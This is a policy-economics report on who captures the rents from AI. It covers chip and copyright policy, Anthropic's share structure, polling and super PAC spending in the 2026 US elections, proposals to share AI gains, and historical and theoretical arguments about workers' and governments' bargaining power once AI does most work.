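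Stricter copyright rules on AI training could help the largest developers. In 2025 an American judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated copies. If the law required licences for all training data, a company with Anthropic's money could buy them, but most newcomers could not. Authors would receive part of the rent, but fewer firms would compete for the rest.

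The American limits on chip exports help leading American AI developers but hurt chipmakers. NVIDIA's forecast of $130 billion for its next quarter assumes no sales to China of compute for data centres. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and the limits make it harder for them to train models. Ending the limits would therefore probably reduce the leading American developers' rents. But the government's stated purpose is national security, so the effect on rents would hardly settle whether to end them.

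Since June 2026 the American government has also controlled the release of the most capable models without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These restrictions hurt the leaders first, because only their models are advanced enough to attract attention, and give followers time to catch up. The effect would reverse if the government applied the same rules to open-weight models. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a strict rule might amount to a ban on the leaders' cheapest competitors.

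Most American states give data centres tax breaks. Where the sales tax is 7 percent, an exemption saves $70 million on every billion dollars' worth of servers. A state that abolished its exemption could collect some of the rent, but it would gain little by acting alone because companies could build in the next state. Faster permits would be a better way to shrink the rent. Anthropic's $5 billion bill for short-notice compute shows how much scarcity is worth to the firms that have capacity. Quicker approval would reduce their gain, just as relaxing the zoning rules that raise house prices would reduce homeowners' gain, though neighbours would bear more noise and perhaps higher electricity bills.

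Public contracts are small compared with private demand. In 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic now earns about $200 million a day.

Governments can also protect a rent by failing to enforce competition law. American judges have declined to break up Google or Meta, and regulators will now have to consider NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish open-weight models. NVIDIA has a reason to keep the site open, because people who run free models still need chips. But the purchase would give NVIDIA, the AI developers' most important supplier, control of the main distributor of their cheapest competitors.

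The rents seem to come mostly from technology rather than policy. If all these policies were removed, NVIDIA would still have its designs, the cloud providers their data centers and the developers their know-how. Faster permits and freer chip exports would probably weaken the leaders most, but neither would work quickly.

### Who controls the companies

An owner normally has a share of both the profits and the votes. Anthropic has separated the two, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale.

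| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few matters | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

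The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and they are supposed to balance its profits against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The founders have a single Class F share, which carries so many votes that somebody who bought every other share with a general vote would have only 49.9 percent. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, since they and the employees can overrule the trust. The trust takes over once enough founders have left.

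This makes it harder for beneficiaries to split among themselves as British landowners with railway shares did. A pension fund with shares in Anthropic may also own hundreds of companies that would gain from cheaper AI, but it can't make Anthropic lower its prices. Campaigners who want the company to share its rent would have to persuade seven founders and a few trustees, or go to the government.

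Control is similarly concentrated at other AI developers. Google's two founders hold most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes in Meta. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board.

Some of Anthropic's rent already goes to causes that its owners and staff choose. The company's third-quarter costs included a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Fortune reported that the founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. They can do so without losing control, because the Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote no matter how little other stock they own.

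## Polls, lobbying and proposals: who wants to share the gains from AI

The public will get more of the AI rents than the owners choose to give away only if voters and politicians support sharing them. Americans are uneasy about AI, but someone who wants AI to slow down does not necessarily want to tax the companies that sell it.

### What worries Americans about AI

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers and keeping AI under human control high priorities.

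In the same poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Olson thought that unorganised people might vote against a protected rent once a party had made it an election issue, and either party could still do this with the rents from AI.

Local opposition to AI data centres is strong. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed having one in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Neighbours can hear a data centre and may blame it for their electricity bills, but hardly anyone notices a chipmaker's profit margin.

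### Support for taking half the stock

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. That month the polling firm Verasight described the idea to 1,690 adults, telling a random half that Sanders had proposed it and the other half only that "a Senator" had. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and *What do Americans from both parties agree on* (2026) report the percentages in favour.

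| Group | Sponsor unnamed | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69 | 64 |
| Republicans | 59 | 48 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 81 | 69 |
| Aged 65 and over | 62 | 57 |

The 5-point difference among all adults is about as large as chance could produce between two groups of this size. The larger drop among Republicans suggests the plan would lose some support once the parties began to fight over it.

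These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. Verasight offered no undecided option and no argument against the plan, and only 21 percent strongly favoured it when the question left out Sanders's name. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists objections to the plan, including owners' property rights and the risk of scaring off investors.

CSAIP, a group that promotes sharing the gains from AI, ran a harder test with the polling firm Blue Rose Research, in which 56,000 people read a short argument for and against an economic policy before choosing a side. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 policies tested had more supporters than opponents. The 12 most popular had at least 70 percent support, a lead of at least 40 points.

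Labour market policies, such as retraining, polled significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership. Voters therefore seem more willing to help displaced workers than to take anything from owners. Retraining may help a translator find other work, but owners still keep the rent. CSAIP acknowledges that the most popular policies may not be the best ones for redistributing the gains.

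### Why worry doesn't turn into support for a tax

The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether learning about automation changes what people want from the government. In three survey experiments on American workers, described in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), she gave some participants information about how machines were replacing workers and might do so in future. These participants became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs. But they did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade, or become more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology.

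An earlier experiment on inequality had a similar result. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, recruited about 4,000 Americans online and showed some of them interactive information about income inequality and taxes. The information greatly increased concern about inequality but barely changed support for higher taxes or more help for the poor. Support for the estate tax, however, doubled when people were told that only a tiny share of families pay it.

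Kuziemko and colleagues attributed the small effects partly to low trust in government. Many people also didn't connect the problem with the policy. Someone who thinks AI will destroy jobs may want slower AI, tighter immigration or a new career for their children, and may doubt that politicians would spend the revenue from a new tax well.

The estate tax result is more encouraging for people who want to tax AI rents, because it suggests that voters become more supportive of a tax when they learn they won't pay it. Very few Americans own a large stake in an AI developer, though opponents can reply that millions own a small one through their pensions.

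Neither experiment mentioned the fortunes owners are now making from AI, and both came before ChatGPT. They also measured reactions to a few minutes of reading, which may differ from reactions to losing a job. *Automation and the Welfare State* (Thewissen and Rueda, 2019) found that Europeans in occupations at greater risk of automation favoured redistribution more. In Verasight's survey, 72 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but 63 percent thought AI companies had made no difference to their own finances, and 25 percent felt worse off because of them. If many people lose their jobs to AI, the experiments may be a poor guide.

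### Neighbours, unions, creators and attorneys general

Opponents of data centres have organised most successfully. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and backed limits or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). These groups have bargaining power because a town can refuse the land and permits that a cloud provider needs.

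But they mostly want to keep data centres out, and doing so could increase some AI rents by making compute scarcer. A town that demanded yearly payments for every megawatt would share in the rent, whereas a ban leaves it with the firms that have already built data centres.

Ending tax breaks would be closer to sharing the gains. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres could cost the state about $3.3 billion, according to research by the campaign group Good Jobs First cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). James Talarico called for an end to the exemption and won a seat in the US Senate, but only the Texas legislature can repeal a state tax break.

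Unions have won protection against AI where they could stop work. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, and Hollywood studios agreed not to treat AI output as a writer's work or make writers use AI. Actors won a right to consent and payment when studios use digital copies of them. These contracts protect people who already have a job and a union, and only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union.

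Some unions have also tried to get owners taxed directly. A Californian health workers' union sponsored a ballot measure for a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of the state's billionaires, many of whom made their money in technology. Gioino (2026) notes in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that the measure was trailing the day after the election. Candidates backed by billionaires lost elsewhere the same night, so voters who distrust rich donors don't necessarily vote for a wealth tax.

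Authors, artists and publishers argue that AI developers trained their models on other people's work without paying. Their argument resembles the equal-sacrifice argument that Scheve and Stasavage found in wartime debates, because it is based on what particular people are owed rather than on owners' ability to pay. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books doesn't give them a continuing share of the income from its models.

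State attorneys general have influenced who owns an AI developer. OpenAI began as a charity, and American states supervise charitable assets. OpenAI had planned to end the charity's control of its business, but in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it dropped that part of the plan. In October the two officials allowed a restructuring with conditions, and the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company.

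It is unclear whether the public is better off. OpenAI previously capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and the charity would have received everything above the caps. The foundation's 26 percent stake is worth far more than that claim if OpenAI becomes moderately successful, but the old claim would have been worth more if the company came to earn a large part of the world's income, which is the case that matters most for sharing AI rents.

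### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

The AI industry spends political money mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts their total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is about two hours of NVIDIA's recent operating profit, so the industry could afford to spend far more.

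The two main networks oppose each other. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported.

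| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Two groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
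| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI. His race became the most expensive House primary of the year. Neither network can claim much of a victory, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

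In South Carolina the money became an issue. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Leading the Future had already become cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it had $34 million in hand, according to figures Sataua takes from Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

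The networks have high success rates, but super PACs can raise these by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. In the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed won, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked only at competitive races. She found that the side with money from AI or cryptocurrency companies had lost nine of the twelve races that news organisations had called by the next morning. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency.

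These results aren't clear evidence of a vote against the AI industry. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI boosters, but it also found that Republicans in general were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were. We can't tell whether supporting AI hurt the losing candidates without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. Anger about data centres probably helped Democrats win control of Congress, but so did living costs and the unpopularity of President Trump.

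In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that concentrated wealth will magnify the harm from AI because the very rich already have so much political influence. He contrasts this with the America of the 1950s, when taxes were more progressive and regulation was stronger. The election is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument, since the money could not decide close races. But the money may still have caused alarm, as the Anti-Corn Law League's did, and legislators who watched $8 million go into defeating Bores may hesitate to write a similar law.

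### Federal limits on state AI laws

Since 2025 the AI industry's main aim in Washington has been to stop states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban also covered taxes and fees aimed specifically at AI, so a state could not have taxed AI rents unless it taxed other businesses in the same way. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in protest, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

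President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. New York enacted the RAISE Act the same month. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules that the administration considered too burdensome.

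Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, campaigned against AI money and won his race for the state Senate.

In November 2026 Leading the Future was still campaigning for a single set of national AI rules. Democrats will control the new Congress that meets in January, but Trump keeps his veto, so a law overriding the states would probably need a deal between the parties. Meanwhile, states remain free to experiment, though one that taxes AI heavily may lose data centres and highly paid staff to neighbouring states.

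### How far AI companies disagree

Divisions among those who benefited from the Corn Laws helped to end them, and AI companies are also openly divided. Leading the Future and Public First spent against each other in New York and backed rival candidates in Florida. According to the article on Lieu's site, they disagree most over whether a federal standard should override state laws, but both support some safeguards.

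However, this dispute is over regulation, not over who should receive the rent. Landowners with railway shares could gain from repeal, but Anthropic would not gain from a tax on OpenAI, because the same tax would apply to Anthropic. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent of Americans thought AI companies proposed regulations mainly to benefit themselves and block competition, while 9 percent thought they did it mainly to protect the public.

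The companies have more reason to disagree over prices. AI developers would gain if NVIDIA and the cloud providers charged less, and NVIDIA gains when free models compete with those of its largest customers. Challengers who wanted allies inside the industry might do better by attacking the rent on chips and compute, because AI developers would also gain.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are willing to give up some of the gains. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that the government might take about 3 percent of AI companies' revenue. Their offers are far smaller than what Sanders wants, much as Peel's drainage loans were far smaller than what landowners stood to lose over the following decades.

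### The main proposals

| Proposal | What it takes, and from whom | Who runs it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A rising share of enormous profits, from companies that sign | The company, or a body it names | No leading developer had signed by 2025 |
| Tax on AI use or compute | A few percent of revenue, or a charge on computing, from developers and their customers | Tax office | Amodei's suggestion, and an option in Anthropic's 2025 list |
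| Excess profits tax | Most of the profit above a normal return, from any company | Tax office | Congress last levied one in 1950 to 1953 |
| Sanders's fund | Half the stock, once, from the largest AI companies | Seven-member commission | Bill introduced on 18 June 2026 |
| Altman's American Equity Fund | Shares worth 2.5 percent of market value each year, from large companies | Federal government | An essay of 2021 |
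| Anthropic founders' pledge | 80 percent of the founders' equity | The founders | Voluntary promise |

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 paper by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues, proposes that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become large compared with the world economy. In its illustrative scale, a company keeps all profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, then gives away 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that.

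World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so the obligation would begin at annual profits of $120 billion. If NVIDIA signed the clause and kept earning $77.5 billion a quarter, it would owe about $1.9 billion a year. A company that earned $2.4 trillion a year would owe about $250 billion. The clause would cost today's companies almost nothing, which is why they might sign it. Companies can also trust each other's promises more if a court can enforce them. But a company powerful enough to earn trillions might find ways to move its profits elsewhere, and nobody has tested whether courts could stop it.

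#### Taxes on AI use, compute and excess profits

A 3 percent tax on Anthropic's revenue, at the third quarter's pace, would raise about $2 billion a year, or about $8 for every American adult. A revenue tax is simple because the tax office doesn't have to work out what counts as profit. It also takes money from companies that are running at a loss, such as OpenAI.

Customers might pay part of the tax. If the owner of the best model already charges the law firm in the earlier example the full $20 that its lead is worth, it can't pass on the tax, because the firm would switch to the free model. Where several paid models compete at close to cost, customers would pay the tax through higher prices. A tax on compute would raise the price of using any model, including the free one, because running it takes compute.

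An excess profits tax avoids this problem by exempting the ordinary return, but governments have to define a normal profit, which was already difficult in the 1940s. In 2024, the International Monetary Fund's staff advised against special taxes on AI because they thought such taxes could slow productivity growth. They preferred stronger general taxes on income from capital.

#### A public fund

Sanders's bill would put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. He values the fund at nearly $7 trillion, according to Newsday. An independent commission would hold the voting shares and the fund would pay citizens a yearly dividend, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value a year, each adult would get about $1,000. The bill will lapse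 when this Congress ends in January unless somebody reintroduces it.

Voting shares might give the commission less control than it expects. A fund that received only ordinary shares in Anthropic would get half the profits but could still lose every general vote to the founders' special share. No country covered in this report has taken half of its leading companies' stock except after defeat in war. Japan's occupiers took it from the zaibatsu families, while Sweden's unions tried a much slower plan and failed.

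The security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, raises a different objection in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026). It argues that public ownership would tie the public interest to the companies' profits. A government that depended on NVIDIA's dividends might hesitate to prosecute the company, since cheaper chips would mean smaller payments to voters. Sharing a rent conflicts with shrinking it here because the state, as an owner, would benefit from keeping the rent large.

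Altman's own plan was more gradual. Diamant (2026), in *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*, describes his proposed American Equity Fund, which would pay every adult in cash and company stock. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, Anthropic would contribute about $44 billion in shares a year, or about $160 per adult. If the company issued new shares to do so, the original owners' stake would fall to half in about 28 years.

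#### Company plans and owners' pledges

In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of policies for governments to study, grouped by how badly AI disrupts the labour market. Training grants and faster permits would suit any outcome, a tax on compute or AI output would suit moderate disruption, and public wealth funds with stakes in AI would suit severe disruption. Anthropic did not commit to supporting any of them. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also proposed a public wealth fund, along with shifting taxes from wages towards capital.

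These plans cost the companies nothing until a legislature acts. The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders could move a great deal of money without any law, but the founders decide when to give and to whom, and giving shares to charity usually reduces the donor's taxes. People who lose their jobs to AI would have no claim on the money, and the other shareholders, who own most of the company, have made no such pledge.

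### Whether sharing would slow growth

Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, expects people who lose from AI to demand antitrust suits, taxes and regulation, as the Progressives did. In *Preparing for AI Counterrevolution*, he argues that these measures would eliminate most of the gains. Andrew Carnegie cut the price of steel from $160 a ton in 1875 to $17 in 1898, and many other prices fell while wages rose. Solon advises the industry to avoid talk of income support and to rally the 58 percent of American households that own shares.

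His figures do show slower growth after 1900. Real wages rose 62 percent between 1865 and 1900, about 1.4 percent a year, and then 12.6 percent over the next fifteen years, or 0.8 percent a year. Roosevelt and Taft were prosecuting trusts during those fifteen years. But immigration was also at its height, which probably held wages down, and most of the new combinations that prosecutors left alone did badly anyway.

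Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*. They combined American patent records with tax rates and found that higher personal and corporate income taxes reduced the number and quality of inventions. Part of the effect in any one state came from inventors moving to another, which is a loss to that state but not to the country.

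Comparisons between countries are more favourable to redistribution. Ostry, Berg and Tsangarides (2014), in *Redistribution, Inequality, and Growth*, found that countries which redistributed more did not generally grow more slowly, except perhaps where redistribution was extreme, and that more equal countries grew for longer. Prosperous and well-run countries may find it easier both to redistribute and to grow, so these findings don't prove that a tax on AI would be harmless.

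Whether a tax on AI gains discourages investment depends largely on how it treats risk. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a new AI developer that has a one in ten chance of being worth $20 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average they get back $2 billion. If the state takes half the stock of every company that succeeds and shares none of the losses from those that fail, investors get back $1 billion on average and have no reason to invest. If it takes only half of the value above $10 billion, investors keep $15 billion when the company succeeds, or $1.5 billion on average, and the investment still makes sense.

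The usual defence of a one-time levy like Sanders's is that it falls on companies that already exist, so it cannot undo the investment that built them. That defence works only if investors believe that Congress won't do the same to the next successful industry, which would be harder to believe after seeing it done once. Japan's capital levy did not prevent decades of fast growth, but it followed defeat in a war, so owners could reasonably think that nothing similar would happen again.

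## Economic models of AI: whether workers and states keep their bargaining power

Any law to share AI rents needs a government willing to pass it. Several writers expect governments to become less willing, because AI may remove the reason the powerful shared income in the past. Carvalho (2025) makes this argument most fully in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. European elites gave up money and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because riots threatened their safety and strikes stopped their factories. They also had a reason to fund schools and healthcare, since they needed skilled and healthy workers. If AI and robots do the work, strikes no longer hurt the owners, and if AI also helps the police watch the population, riots are less dangerous. Owners would then have no reason to support a basic income and might try to undo existing public services. Carvalho calls this a tail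 risk, an unlikely outcome that would be very bad.

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites make concessions when the population threatens their power, and AI could remove that threat. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to governments, which need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. It suggests that this need may protect people more than elections do. A government that ruins its people loses tax revenue, and soldiers may refuse an order to shoot their neighbours. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. A ruler funded by oil gains little by educating the population, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in the same position.

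The argument holds only if owners and rulers shared income because they needed people, AI could replace people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and votes alone would not make up for the resulting loss of bargaining power.

### The handloom weavers and Ricardo's change of mind

Machines have already made one large group of skilled workers dispensable. In late eighteenth-century Britain, spinning machines made yarn cheap, and many people who had spun at home took up weaving, which paid well. Then factory owners installed power looms, each of which could produce more cotton cloth than 10 to 20 handloom weavers. Handloom weavers earned 240 pence a week on average in 1806, about twice a factory worker's pay, according to research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reported in Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* By 1820 they earned 99 pence, a quarter less than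 a factory worker.

MIT's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, a summary of the same research, explains why so few weavers changed jobs. Machines already did the spinning, cotton factories grew too slowly to hire many weavers before the 1820s, and many weavers disliked factory conditions and discipline. Hundreds of thousands remained weavers while their real earnings fell to about a quarter of their peak. Real wages across Britain hardly rose between the late 1700s and the 1820s, although factory owners made huge profits.

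In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he withdrew this view in a new chapter of his *Principles*. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500 while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after he takes his usual £2,000 out of the goods, only £5,500 remains for the next year's wages. If the machine keeps earning him £2,000 a year, he is no worse off, but he pays £7,500 less in wages, and the workers who lived on that money have lost their jobs. Ricardo thought that cheaper goods might eventually let owners save more and hire again.

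Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers gain from a new technology when it creates other work for them and they have enough power to claim a share. The weavers had neither the other work nor the power. Few of them could vote, and Parliament banned unions from 1799 until 1824. When about 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in August 1819 to demand political reform, cavalry charged the crowd and killed as many as 18 of them.

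The weavers' case supports the claim that people get little once owners no longer need them. But the weavers lacked votes as well as leverage, so their case can't show which mattered more. Britain's later reforms also came while factories were hiring more people every decade, so the weavers' grandchildren could strike. The next generation would not have that leverage if AI did nearly all the work.

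### Whether owners shared only because they needed people

Some of the historical record doesn't fit the claim. Bread buyers did not strike to get the Corn Laws repealed in 1846, and Theodore Roosevelt began prosecuting the trusts during a boom. Retired people neither work nor fight, yet governments pay them large pensions, partly because so many of them vote. Defenders of the claim can reply that pensioners paid taxes for decades, and that current workers support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. People who had never had a job could not make the same case.

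The claim that owners and governments share wealth because they need people's work or military service is stronger for the largest changes. Scheve and Stasavage found steep taxes on the rich where governments had conscripted mass armies, and American unions gained most when strikes threatened war production. This need was one of several reasons for sharing, and probably the main one when owners lost the most.

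### Whether AI could replace workers, soldiers and taxpayers

Economists disagree most about work. If AI leaves a few essential tasks to people, those tasks can become more valuable. Suppose a home visit by a nurse costs £100, of which £60 pays the nurse and £40 pays a clerk for paperwork. If AI does the paperwork for £1, the visit costs £61. Labour's share of the cost falls only from 100 to 98 percent, and cheaper visits may increase demand for nurses. But the clerk loses £40 a visit, so workers as a group earn less unless people buy about two-thirds more visits.

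When earlier machines took over physical work, people moved to jobs that needed more thought. Carvalho thinks this option is disappearing, because if AI takes over the thinking too, there may be no other kind of work to move to. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to have, which would make them easier to replace. For example, a student who reads that an AI model beats 85 percent of competitive programmers has less reason to learn programming.

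Even if some human tasks remain, they might protect only the people who do them. The Hollywood writers won their contract because studios needed them. If AI did everything except nursing and a few other jobs, nurses could win a great deal by striking, but they would have no particular reason to share the gains with unemployed clerks. Many of those clerks would be trying to become nurses, which would push down nurses' pay.

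Carvalho cites some evidence on policing from Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduce further protests. China is a one-party state, so this doesn't show that elected governments would do the same. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about the loss of people who can refuse orders, because an army of drones would obey an order that conscripts might not.

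Governments are still far from depending on AI for revenue. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from a think tank that opposes special taxes on AI, notes that personal income tax and social security contributions each provide about a quarter of tax revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A government losing its wage taxes would have a strong motive to tax AI companies heavily. That would move some of the rent from owners to the state, but the state might not spend it on its citizens. The companies would also gain influence, since a government that depends on a few taxpayers has to keep them happy.

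### What oil states did with the money

Oil states offer a test of what rulers do when they have little need for their people's labour, and the results varied widely. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor in 1970, each had a single ruler for decades afterwards, and both earned about $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman built public services quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

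Eibl and Hertog argue that the Gulf monarchies, and Oman above all, shared their income because they faced a credible threat of revolt, even though they did not need workers. This weakens the claim that sharing depends on labour, and makes AI's effect on policing and protest the more important part of the argument. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who gives way to a threat can take the money back later, and that AI would help governments spot a revolt before it became dangerous.

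Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. It taxes oil profits at 78 percent and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but strong democracies did not. This evidence suggests that elections can be enough if a country has strong institutions before the money arrives.

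It is uncertain how far to trust the comparison. *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps* (2026), a mathematical study of communities that rely on extractive industries, notes that researchers still find it hard to explain when the curse occurs and whether a place can escape it. Oil money also leaves voters, judges and soldiers in their roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as officials rely on AI to draft and carry out laws and citizens find the results harder to understand or challenge.

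Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out organised resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of human influence makes the next one easier, and people do little to resist. But people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened, just as depositors can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Fear of losing their jobs could lead workers to organise while employers still need them. The votes against data centres in November 2026 support Jedlička's objection, since most of those voters had not lost anything to AI. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that companies will use their growing wealth to influence both politics and public opinion, and that countries which hold back will fall behind others. The industry's poor results in the same elections suggest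 that money doesn't yet buy that influence reliably.

### What happens to tax revenue when pay shrinks

Suppose a country has an income of £100, of which 60 percent goes to labour and the rest to capital, and it taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. These invented rates raise £24, close to the American tax total of about 25 percent of national output. If labour's share falls to 30 percent and nothing else changes, revenue falls by almost a fifth, to £19.50.

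| | Labour share 60 percent | Labour share 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on pay, at 30 percent | £18.00 | £9.00 |
| Tax on capital income, at 15 percent | £6.00 | £10.50 |
| Total | £24.00 | £19.50 |
| Rate on capital income needed to raise £24 | 15 percent | 21.4 percent |

Growth could hide the problem or remove it. If AI made the country 23 percent richer, the lower share would still bring in £24, but total pay would fall from £60 to £37 and more people would need help. If income doubled, total pay would still be £60 and revenue would rise to £39. A shortage of revenue is therefore most likely if AI replaces workers without making the country much richer.

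Raising the tax on pay would eventually stop working. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of national output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + e × s)

The most that a tax on labour income can raise depends on labour's share of income, s, and on how strongly people cut their hours when a tax reduces their take-home pay, e. With e at 0.5, the maximum falls from 46 percent of output when labour's share is 60 percent to 26 percent when it is 30 percent. If labour's share fell to 5 percent, the maximum would be less than 5 percent of output. These ceilings are theoretical. They assume that the amount of capital stays the same, and reaching them requires tax rates of 77 percent or more.

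### Compensating the losers

If a technology makes a country richer, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In a 2019 paper, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz asked how a government could arrange this without discouraging the technology. One answer is to tax people who gained without doing anything. Suppose a new machine lowers workers' income by £40, earns its owners £60 and raises the value of scarce land by £80, because the new factories need sites. A government can tax £40 of the landowners' gain and give it to the workers. The tax doesn't reduce the number of machines built or the amount of land.

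Where such taxes are difficult, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest steering technology itself. A tax on robots that replace workers gives companies a reason to develop tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood note that this helps only while workers still have something to contribute. Once AI can do nearly everything more cheaply, few jobs remain that better tools could improve.

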